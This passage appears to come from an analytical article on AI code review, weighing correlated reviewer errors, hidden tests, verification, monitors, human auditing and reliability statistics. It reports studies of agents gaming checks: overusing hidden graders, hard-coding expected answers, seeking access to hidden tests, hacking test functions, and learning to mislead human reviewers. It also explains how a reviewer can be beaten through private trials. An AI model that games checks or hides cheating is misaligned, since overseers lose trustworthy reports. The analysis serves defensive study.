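Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli warns that the figures may differ for code review, where a reviewer can also run the code. The panel also included models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

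Choosing reviewers from different companies may seem the obvious remedy, but in Kohli's test the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can help less than people expect. For two reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses, their formula gives

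P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of defects get past both. Replacing one with an equally accurate reviewer from another model family would cut that to 3.3% if it lowered the correlation to 0.26. But if the replacement missed 15% of defects, 4.3% would get past both, which is no better than the original pair.

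Those two correlations come from the experiment itself, in which 15 open models judged whether claims were true. The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

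Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The shop could ask two reviewers whether a function ever refunds more than the customer paid and, separately, whether it never does. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The method can't detect the more dangerous case, in which both reviewers consistently give the same wrong answer.

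### When the author and the reviewer share a model

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examines how often AI products review their own work. The study identified 2.8 million pull requests that AI agents wrote on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 248,641 of these had an AI review, usually by the same product that wrote the code. Among pull requests with an AI review, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own, while Claude Code reviewed 0.5% of its own.

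Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q all left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on the others, while Codex showed almost no difference. But a minority of heavily reviewed pull requests accounted for most of the gap, and the two groups of pull requests may have contained different kinds of code.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't determine from their data whether sharing a model with the AI that wrote the code makes a reviewer miss more defects, because one product may use several models and different products may use the same one. They also had no record of which pull requests were defective, so they propose planting known defects and comparing reviewers that are the same as the author, related to it or unrelated.

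They also raise self-preference, a tendency of AI judges to favour outputs that resemble their own, which researchers have reported since 2024. A reviewer with self-preference may be able to detect a fault but still rate code in a familiar style too highly, so changing the code's names and layout might help. Those changes wouldn't fix a shared blind spot, such as a failure to recognise that gift cards need separate treatment.

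A controlled experiment found mixed results on whether it matters if the same model writes and reviews the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

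| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes on review. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. But on Claude's ten failed programs, Codex did no better than Claude. Each repaired three, and Codex also broke 13 programs that had worked, which a reviewer that could only approve or reject wouldn't have done. Claude was the stronger model on these problems, and that may matter more than whether the reviewer and the author were different models.

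A coding agent that shares a model with its reviewer can also get defects past the reviewer without trying to. Suppose the shop's coding agent checks its own work with the reviewer's model before opening a pull request, and fixes every defect it notices. With the figures from the worked example, it fixes 90 of every 100 defects. The remaining ten are the five that this model never detects and about five that it missed by chance. The reviewer will miss all of the first group and almost none of the second, so its miss rate is 53% on this code, compared with 10% on code the agent hasn't checked.

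The two checks together still stop nearly 95 defects in 100, so the agent should keep checking its work. But the reviewer contributes far less than you would expect from its test results. A monitor that looks for cheating would find none, because the agent has not learned anything about the reviewer or tried to mislead it.

### The dispute over Claude reviewing Claude

Anthropic's review process has publicly drawn this objection. Clinton says that each of the company's review agents has a narrow focus, that such agents "do not share biases and blindspots", and that one can catch another's mistake. Clinton doesn't report how often two agents miss the same defect.

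A narrow focus can correct a failure of attention. An agent told to examine only payments is more likely to think of gift cards than one looking for any kind of problem. But a narrow focus can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and it may reduce the overlap that lets agents catch each other's mistakes. If only the payments agent checks refund arithmetic, a security agent won't catch a wrong refund that the payments agent misses, even if the two have different blind spots.

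paddo argues that if Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes will share it, and that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In tests on changes from a real codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed.

paddo's own process sends code that Claude has reviewed to Codex, Grok or Gemini. The log for September 20 to October 27, 2026 includes 51 reviews by a second model of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and 29 found a serious one. In one case, Codex and Grok each noticed that the code would count a refund twice if the payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

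Paddo describes these numbers as rough. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were introduced after Claude's review. One large pull request produced 12 of the 29 serious findings. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them.

The log also has no second Claude review of the same 51 changes for comparison. A second review might have found some of the same bugs just because it was another attempt. So the log is good evidence that one Claude review isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the next reviewer has to be a different model.

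### What prompts, contexts, tools and models can change

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model. The test used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each containing five planted errors. One Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%).

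Even so, Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses were independent. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in these runs, and two reviews from different models did not do significantly better than two from GPT-5.4. Claude scored higher than any of the outside models on code alone. The material was in Korean, a program matched findings to errors, and Song couldn't verify the Claude records against the model's original output.

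According to Song, Claude did not do significantly better at reviewing its own material in a new session than in the session where it had written it, and it found largely the same errors in both. Asking it to review again in the original session made the results worse. A new session does remove the conversation in which the author explained why the change was right, and UT Austin's course slides *Models should verify each other* warn that this explanation can anchor a reviewer.

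Rewording a prompt seems to help even less. Kohli's panel was worth 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes under three wordings, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that to 1.94. Neither Kohli nor Song tested giving reviewers different jobs, which is a bigger change than rewording one question.

Tools can make a larger difference in principle, because they give the reviewer new facts. A model that misjudges what a refund function does may correct its mistake after running it. But if the model also chooses which cases to run, it may never test a gift card refund. Tests that someone else wrote are more independent of the reviewer than tests it writes itself.

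Models from different families are trained differently, so their knowledge differs somewhat. The results from Song, Xiang and Gorbett suggest that adding a model from another family can help if it is about as capable as the first. But no model can supply a rule that nobody wrote down, such as the shop's rule on gift-card refunds.

Teams can also make their reviewers more alike by accident. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. The same could happen if a company tunes all its reviewers on the same past incidents. Each would get better at catching those bugs, but a larger share of the remaining defects would be ones they all miss.

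### People who read the AI's summary

A human reviewer also adds a check, and people plausibly have different blind spots from models. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. But Kohli drew the answers at random from the pool of 100 people, so the estimate leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

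People and AI can also miss the same things without influencing each other. In Anthropic's experiment on permission requests, the testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which were the ones that most needed a second reviewer.

Monperrus's proposed workflow would make people more dependent on the AI, because a person would normally read only a structured summary of what the agents agreed on. Shen and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes describe a defect and approve the patch anyway, so such a summary can still be useful. But most of the mistaken approvals in their study did not mention the defect, and someone who read only the review would have had almost no chance of noticing it. The summary could also leave out a correct warning from one agent that the others outvoted.

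An engineer who reads the code as well as the summary has a better chance of catching a problem the summary omits, but the order may matter. If the summary of the refund change covers only rounding, the engineer may concentrate on rounding and never think about gift cards. Reading the code and noting any concerns before opening the summary would keep the two checks more separate.

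## Defences against gaming, and whether people are harder to game

Even if a company adds more AI reviewers, an agent can keep revising its code until they all accept it. Companies can also hide part of the evaluation, require evidence instead of opinions, monitor agents for cheating, and have people audit a sample of approvals. These defences all leave gaps, but people make mistakes too, so the case for keeping human reviewers depends partly on whether they are harder to game.

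### Hidden tests, and how feedback reveals them

McCarthy explains that StrongDM keeps many of its test scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agent never sees them and can't write the expected answers into its code. The agent's best chance of passing these holdout scenarios is to write code that works in general.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips. An automatic loop kept each new version that ran faster on a known set of configurations. Nobody told the models to cheat. Of 53 programs that got at least 5% faster, 16 failed to carry the gain over to a holdout, a configuration that Gallego had kept back until the end. In 11 of those 16, the model had in effect tuned the code to the known configurations and neglected the rest, and two of the 11 gave wrong results on the holdout.

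Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the hidden configuration. In four cases, a model wrote special code for that configuration and passed the hidden test. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran those tasks, the special code disappeared.

A holdout set can also leak through its results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 variables and randomly assigned labels, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. The analyst chose variables that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the holdout set, combined 500 of them, and measured over 63% accuracy on the same holdout set. Using the holdout set to choose variables had spoiled it as a test, even though the analyst never looked at its data directly.

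Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit the damage. If an agent has received k bits of feedback, meaning k yes-or-no answers, it has received one of at most 2^k possible messages. If a faulty program written without any feedback would pass the hidden tests by luck with probability β, then after the feedback

P(faulty program passes) ≤ 2^k × β

Suppose the shop has 20 hidden scenarios, drawn at random from real orders. A function that gets half of all refunds wrong has about a one-in-a-million chance (0.5²⁰) of passing all 20. If the shop reports which of the 20 passed, the agent gets 20 bits of information, and the upper limit on that chance rises to 1, so the test guarantees nothing by the second submission. If the shop reports only whether the whole set passed, and stops at the first pass, an agent that is still submitting has received only "fail" results. Its chance of getting such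 a function through by luck within 20 submissions is at most 20 in a million.

These are worst-case limits, and an agent may make little use of the feedback it gets. But even if nothing leaks, hidden scenarios can easily miss rare faults. A function that gets 1% of refunds wrong would pass a set of 20 random scenarios 82% of the time.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout to make a holdout set last longer by controlling access to it. If a result on the holdout set is close to the result on the visible data, the algorithm only confirms that. If the two differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. The shop could likewise limit how often agents run the hidden scenarios, and write new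 scenarios once they reach the limit.

Agents tend to use whatever access they have. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that called the hidden grader 128 times and kept the settings that scored best. An AI judge still marked its work as valid. In one experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), failure reports included the expected answers, and Codex wrote those answers into its code. The recommended fix is to show an agent its inputs and its own answers but never the correct answers.

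*CoHARL* (2026) presents a system in which a model rewrites the software around a coding agent. In one search, an automatic gate rejected all six proposed rewrites because in each one the model tried to restore access to hidden tests. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeated selection, to keep the scoring code where the model can't see it and to check the winning programs on held-out data after the search.

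A failed hidden test doesn't prove that an agent was gaming the visible ones, since honest mistakes caused half of such failures in the experiment by Gabor and colleagues. The shop has reason to reject the code either way.

### Evidence in place of opinions

An AI reviewer's approval is an opinion, and a persuasive pull request description can influence it. A company can instead require evidence that a program can check, such as a test, because the wording of the pull request doesn't affect whether a test passes. A reviewer that reports a double refund would have to supply a test in which the function pays twice. A coding agent that claims to have fixed the bug would have to supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

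A failing test can prove that a defect exists, but as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, code that passes has only survived the tests so far. Requiring a reproduced failure also prevents a reviewer from reporting a real fault that it suspects but can't trigger, such as one that occurs only when two refunds arrive at the same instant. The rule would reduce false alarms but increase misses, unless the reviewer could refer unproven suspicions to a person.

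A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a program called a verifier checks that the code meets it. Here is a refund function in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Refund(paid: int) returns (refund: int)
  requires paid >= 0
  ensures 0 <= refund <= paid
{
  refund := 0;
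}
```

The `requires` line is what the function may assume, and the `ensures` line is what must be true when it finishes. Here, the refund must not be negative or exceed what the customer paid. Zero meets both conditions for every possible payment, so the proof is valid, but no customer gets money back. If the programmer added `ensures refund == paid`, the verifier would reject the function. Even then, the specification would omit gift cards and allow two refunds for the same item.

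*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that code can pass a verifier without being proved to do what it should. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code and tested it on a standard set of programming exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` line, which states what must be true of a program's result. The model wasn't cheating, since the method's example prompt had no such line either. The researchers' own system always ties the code to a separate specification, but on two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a manual check of verified programs found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

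Models can learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained with Dafny's verdict as its reward learned to return constants that satisfied weak specifications, much like the refund function above, and to call helper functions that already contained the answer. Dafny correctly verified these programs each time. If the model also writes the specification, it can make the task trivial, so the training method in *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true`.

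Vempaty and colleagues recommend that engineers test a specification by giving it wrong answers. If the shop tries a $15 payment with a refund of zero, the specification above accepts it, which shows that the specification is too weak. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) goes further by letting an audit of the submitted code overrule the verifier.

Proof works well when the specification covers what matters. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attack on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on hostile inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere, one in the unverified code that reads archive files and one in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

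Proof tools can have bugs too. The security company Trail of Bits found one in Lean that made a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear valid, as it explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed an extra one, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. According to the newsletter Computer Things, errors of this kind are much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong.

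### Monitors that measure and monitors that reward

A company can also use an AI monitor to check an agent's work for cheating. How much it can trust the monitor depends on how it uses the verdicts.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate coding models, and ten of them cheat. The monitor flags eight of those ten, along with nine of the 90 honest models. If the company discards every flagged model, 83 remain and two of them cheat, so the share of cheaters falls from 10% to 2.4%. If it instead trains the flagged models until the monitor stops flagging them, all 100 will pass, but the training may teach the cheaters to conceal their cheating, so up to ten may still cheat.

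Using a monitor during training can also teach a model not to cheat. Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, to solve problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its answers. Without a safeguard, the model learned to use the loophole and cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. A monitor that was always right brought this below 1%, whether the researchers reduced the reward for flagged answers or left those answers out of training.

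A monitor that was right 90% of the time was less reliable, and the scoring explains one failure. An honest but wrong answer scored 0.5 points for its format. A cheating answer scored 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't, for an average of 0.8 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5). On problems that the model couldn't solve, cheating therefore scored higher on average than an honest attempt. If a caught cheat had scored −0.5 instead, the average would have been −0.1. But this penalty would also take more points from honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

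Accuracy alone didn't determine which monitor worked best. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it eliminated the cheating. An AI judge was right on 67% of examples before training and only about 50% during it. Penalties based on its verdicts still limited cheating because it flagged most of the cheats, but it also flagged so much honest work that the model learned less programming. The researchers ran each setup only a few times, and results varied between runs. Including an AI judge in the reward can also make the problem worse. In an early pilot for *CoHARL* that based the reward on both tests and a judge, the share of tasks that the model falsely presented as complete rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

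Since agents can also revise their work to satisfy a monitor's objections, the company could keep a second monitor whose verdicts go only to people. If the first monitor then raised fewer alarms while the second raised as many as before, the agents would probably be learning to satisfy the first without behaving better. The second monitor would lose some of its value if managers used it to choose between versions of the agent, but choosing one of four versions reveals only two bits of information about the monitor, while training against it could reveal thousands.

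### Auditing a sample and planting defects

People can audit a sample of the AI reviewer's approvals, as Anthropic's staff do. If they audit a share a of all approvals at random and recognise a share s of the bad ones they see, the chance of finding at least one of n bad approvals is

1 − (1 − a × s)^n

With 5% of approvals audited, this gives:

| Bad approvals | Auditors recognise half | Auditors recognise a tenth |
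|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 92% | 39% |

Even in the best of these cases, the auditors would find only two or three of the 100 bad approvals.

Recognising half may be optimistic for a quick read. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) asked two teams of engineers to judge AI-written patches from the title, summary and code, spending about five minutes on each patch. Of 36 patches that had failed hidden tests, one team called three incorrect and the other called four. The researchers had included 25 unusually hard patches, whose failure an AI model couldn't explain even when it knew the outcome, but each team found only one of the other 11. Auditors who can run the code should do better, and a company that audits only 5% of changes can spend more than five minutes on each.

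A shop can use planted defects to measure an AI reviewer's miss rate rather than guess it. It puts known faults into sound changes, submits the changes to the reviewer, and removes the faults before release. If the reviewer passes 30 of 200, its miss rate on planted defects is 15%, give or take five percentage points. Planted defects can also test the auditors. Suppose the auditors recognise ten of 40 planted defects, or 25%, and find six real bad approvals in a 5% sample of all approvals. The sample probably contained about 24 bad approvals, which implies about 480 among all approvals. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six real finds, but it is far more informative than reporting six.

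A very crude planted test case can reveal a broken evaluator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test of a benchmark with a fake agent that only repeated its instructions, and some of the benchmark's automatic checks gave it credit.

Planted defects, like other tests, cover only faults that someone thought of. They may also be easier to spot than faults in code that an agent has revised to win approval. The shop could make them harder to spot by letting its coding agent revise the planted changes in response to the reviewer's comments, with a hidden test to confirm that each fault remains.

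The measurements also go out of date. When Shahidi and colleagues retuned an AI judge for the current version of a coding agent, its chance-corrected agreement with the final decisions on 17 recent changes rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent, it fell from 0.50 to about zero. These samples are small, but they suggest that a company should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the reviewer.

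### Whether people are harder to game

People can be gamed too, which is the best reply to all these worries about AI reviewers. Monperrus already regards human approval of agents' code as a rubber stamp, and a model could learn what makes people approve code.

The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they instead rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because participants in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

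The students approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9% afterwards. Training had barely improved the model at writing correct programs, but its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded a model for full correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

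The model trained on an automatic check that resembled those students' habits, not on their verdicts, and it still got more faulty code past them. If an engineer reviews code after an AI and looks for the same things, code that agents have revised to satisfy the AI may get past the engineer too.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll weakened the evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which examined the experiment's code. In the experiment's other task, answering questions about a story, the model saw so little of each story that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward model saw none of the story. Because the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to be persuasive. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the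 reward hacking disappeared.

They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is. The rise to 47.9% is therefore evidence that people can be gamed when the reward is weak, but not a good estimate of how often current models game them.

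People can also become easier to satisfy even when the model is not being trained. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study did not measure code quality. But the pattern resembles the testers' declining attention in Anthropic's study of permission requests. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person.

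On a single attempt, a person may well be easier to fool than a good AI reviewer, but the comparison changes if an agent or attacker can practise. Suppose a certain fault can be written in many ways, and the AI reviewer always misses the same 1% of them while a person misses half. If the agent submits two randomly chosen versions, at least one gets past the AI 2% of the time and past the person 75% of the time. But an agent with a copy of the AI reviewer can test versions in private and submit only one that passes. After about 140 private trials, the fault gets past the AI 75% of the time, as often as it got past the person in two submissions, and after 500 it gets through 99% of the time.

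A limit on review rounds doesn't stop an attacker from testing code on a private copy of the AI reviewer, because those trials never reach the merge gate. The shop can keep its reviewer's instructions secret, but an attacker can often buy access to the same model. Nobody can make a private copy of the payments engineer, who would also probably get suspicious after seeing a few versions of the same strange function. Monperrus also concedes that instructions hidden in code are a danger only to AI reviewers.

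Defenders also benefit from being able to copy and query an AI reviewer. They can test it on 2,000 planted defects, change its instructions and repeat the test. A person spending ten minutes on each defect would need more than 300 hours for one round. A trick that fools one copy of the AI will usually fool the others, but a company can also apply a successful fix to every copy at once. It can't update its engineers that way, although a trick that works on one engineer may fail on another.

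People may also ask questions that the agent couldn't prepare for. For example, an engineer might call the finance team to ask what happens to gift cards. This protection is weaker if reviewers are predictable, as Wen's participants were with their few simple tests, or if the company trains its agents on past human approvals.

How hard people are to game therefore depends on how a company uses them. An engineer who audits changes at random, runs the code and chooses new questions each time is hard to game, especially if the verdicts aren't used in training. An engineer who reads the AI's summary at the end of a long queue and clicks approve is probably easier to fool than the AI.

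## High-stakes code: the cost of a missed defect, proof of reliability and legal sign-off

A review in which an engineer runs the code and asks new questions each time is hard to game but expensive. No company can afford to review every change its agents write this way, so it has to decide which changes justify the expense.

### When human review pays for itself

Suppose an AI reviewer already checks every change, and a company is considering whether a person should check it too. Leaving aside the other benefits of review, such as shared knowledge of the code, the extra check is worth its cost when

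p × m × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that a change contains a serious defect, m is the share of those defects that the AI reviewer misses, and h is the share of the missed defects that a person would catch. L is the average loss from a serious defect that gets through, and c is the cost of one human review, including the delay.

For the online shop's refund code, p might be 1%, m 10%, h 20% and c $100. Human review would stop one serious defect per 5,000 changes (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002). Those 5,000 reviews would cost $500,000, so they are worthwhile only if a serious defect costs more than that on average. This threshold is well below the cost of a bug that pays out $2 million in false refunds, but far above the cost of a broken help page.

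The main claims on both sides of the debate are claims about m and h. Critics of AI review argue that m is higher in use than in tests, because agents revise their code until the reviewer approves it. Monperrus argues that people rubber-stamp agents' code, which would put h close to zero. With p and c unchanged, the threshold moves as follows:

| Situation | m | h | Loss at which human review pays |
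|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% | 20% | $500,000 |
| Agents game the AI reviewer | 40% | 20% | $125,000 |
| The person rubber-stamps | 10% | 2% | $5 million |
| Both | 40% | 2% | $1.25 million |

If both sides are right, human review is a worse investment than it was under the original figures, even though the AI reviewer misses four times as many defects. The company would do better to improve the human review than to drop it. If spending $200 on each review instead of $100 brought h back to 20%, the threshold would fall from $1.25 million to $250,000.

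The value of h can be much lower than a person's overall success rate. In Anthropic's experiment on permission requests, testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, refusing only 5.2% of them. If code reviewers did no better, the original threshold would rise to about $1.9 million.

Gaming can also change h in either direction. An agent might win approval with a phrase that sways only language models, leaving a defect that any engineer would notice. It might also write code that nobody can follow, as the trained model did in the study by Wen and colleagues, so that people would miss more defects too.

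It may be better to add a second AI reviewer before adding a person. In Song's test, one Claude review missed 94 planted errors, and a GPT-5.4 review found 29 (31%) of them. If a second AI review costs $20 and catches 30% of the serious defects that the first misses, it pays for itself once the average loss exceeds about $67,000. It would also cut m to 7%, so adding a person would pay for itself only above an average loss of about $714,000, or more if the remaining defects are also hard for people to find.

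### What the loss should include

A few extreme cases can account for most of L, so an estimate based on recent incidents may be far too low. Even a correct average can mislead a small company. In the formula, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $60 million counts the same as a certain loss of $60,000, but a company with $5 million in the bank would not survive the larger loss. Such a company should be willing to pay more for review than the formula implies.

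A company may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If a faulty change exposes card numbers, customers and banks bear part of the cost, and a patient may die if a change makes a drug pump deliver the wrong dose. A company that counts only its own expenses will set L too low, which is one reason for outside rules on who must check the code.

Engineers can sometimes reduce L directly. Suppose the shop's payment system caps refunds at $50,000 a day, and staff investigate whenever it reaches the cap. A refund bug that triggers the cap would then cost about $50,000 instead of $2 million, and under the original figures, human review of ordinary refund changes would cost more than it saves. Changes to the cap would still need human review, since they could remove the protection from all other refund changes.

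### How many changes it takes to prove a low failure rate

A company could justify removing the person if it showed that changes approved by AI almost never fail badly. Let q be the chance that an approved change fails badly. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n changes is

(1 − q)^n

If 1 in 10,000 changes fails badly, the chance of merging n changes without a bad failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 changes. A company that has merged 30,000 changes without a bad failure can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fails badly. With one bad failure, the company would need about 47,000 changes to support the same claim. Butler and Finelli used the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for programs that process one input after another.

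High volume makes this evidence easier to collect. Anthropic merged 30,000 changes on its busiest day. At 10,000 changes a year, the shop would need three years to merge that many. It would need 60 years to reach that number in the refund code alone, which gets 500 changes a year. Help-page changes can't make up the difference, because they provide little evidence of how often a refund change fails.

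A company that merges more changes needs a lower failure rate. At 30,000 changes a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means three bad failures every day. To be 95% confident that it will average less than one bad failure a year, a company needs about three years without one, whatever its volume. A company that merges ten times as many changes gathers evidence ten times as fast, but it must also prove a rate ten times lower.

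Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem another way. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. If we count changes instead of hours, a company that has merged 30,000 changes without a bad failure has only an even chance of merging the next 30,000 without one. To justify more confidence, the company needs evidence other than its clean record.

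### Late failures and new models

The figure of 30,000 assumes the company has seen every bad failure. If it checks each change one month after merging, and only a tenth of bad failures have been discovered by then, a clean record over 30,000 changes rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Probably nobody would ever see such a fault on a single computer, but it would appear about once a year across 5,000 computers. Security flaws are worse, because an attacker who finds one can trigger it at will.

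The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this could make the program. Past results are a guide to a new system only if it closely resembles the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

Replacing an AI reviewer's model is a bigger change than most repairs. If the shop replaces the model every two months, each one reviews about 1,700 code changes. Even a perfect record on those would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560.

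The shop could also look at how earlier model upgrades went. For a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from no prior opinion. By the same reasoning, after eight upgrades without trouble, the chance that the ninth goes well is 90%. A 10% chance of a bad upgrade may be acceptable for help pages but is high for the refund code.

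Planted defects can partly overcome these limits. If a new model catches all of 3,000 planted serious defects, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 defects of that kind. If 1% of changes contain a serious defect, fewer than 1 in 100,000 changes would contain one and still be approved. The company could run this test in a day, before the new model approves anything, instead of waiting for years of clean changes.

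The result holds only if the planted defects are as hard to catch as real ones. AI reviewers are still far from this standard, as their results on the Django patches showed.

### Software that can kill people

Testing cannot prove that software is reliable enough for systems where failure is most dangerous. Butler and Finelli consider software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, it would take an average of about 1.1 million years of testing to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

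The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical system fails on average once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of that system in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

In theory, a majority vote of several separately written programs could reach such levels. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in a trillion.

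Butler and Finelli show how a company could wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. A company that took this as proof of independence would estimate that the voting system fails three times in 100 million hours, a rate more than 300 times too low.

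Testers would need a similar amount of evidence for a panel of AI reviewers. To show with 95% confidence that the panel misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 serious defects, they would have to plant about 30,000 defects, and at least one reviewer would have to catch each of them.

These limits apply equally to human reviewers. No study cited so far comes close to showing that they let through fewer than 1 in 10,000 serious defects, and human teams also change as engineers join and leave. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often. A defender of AI review can make the same argument, but only where careful measurements of both show that the human reviewers are worse.

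*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. Standards therefore also regulate how companies develop and check software, including who does the checking.

### What the rules require

Companies that handle card payments have to follow PCI DSS, a security standard. According to WithPCI's copy of the standard, they can use manual reviews, automated reviews or a combination. If they review code manually, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. A company that relies on automated review therefore doesn't have to find a second person to read the code.

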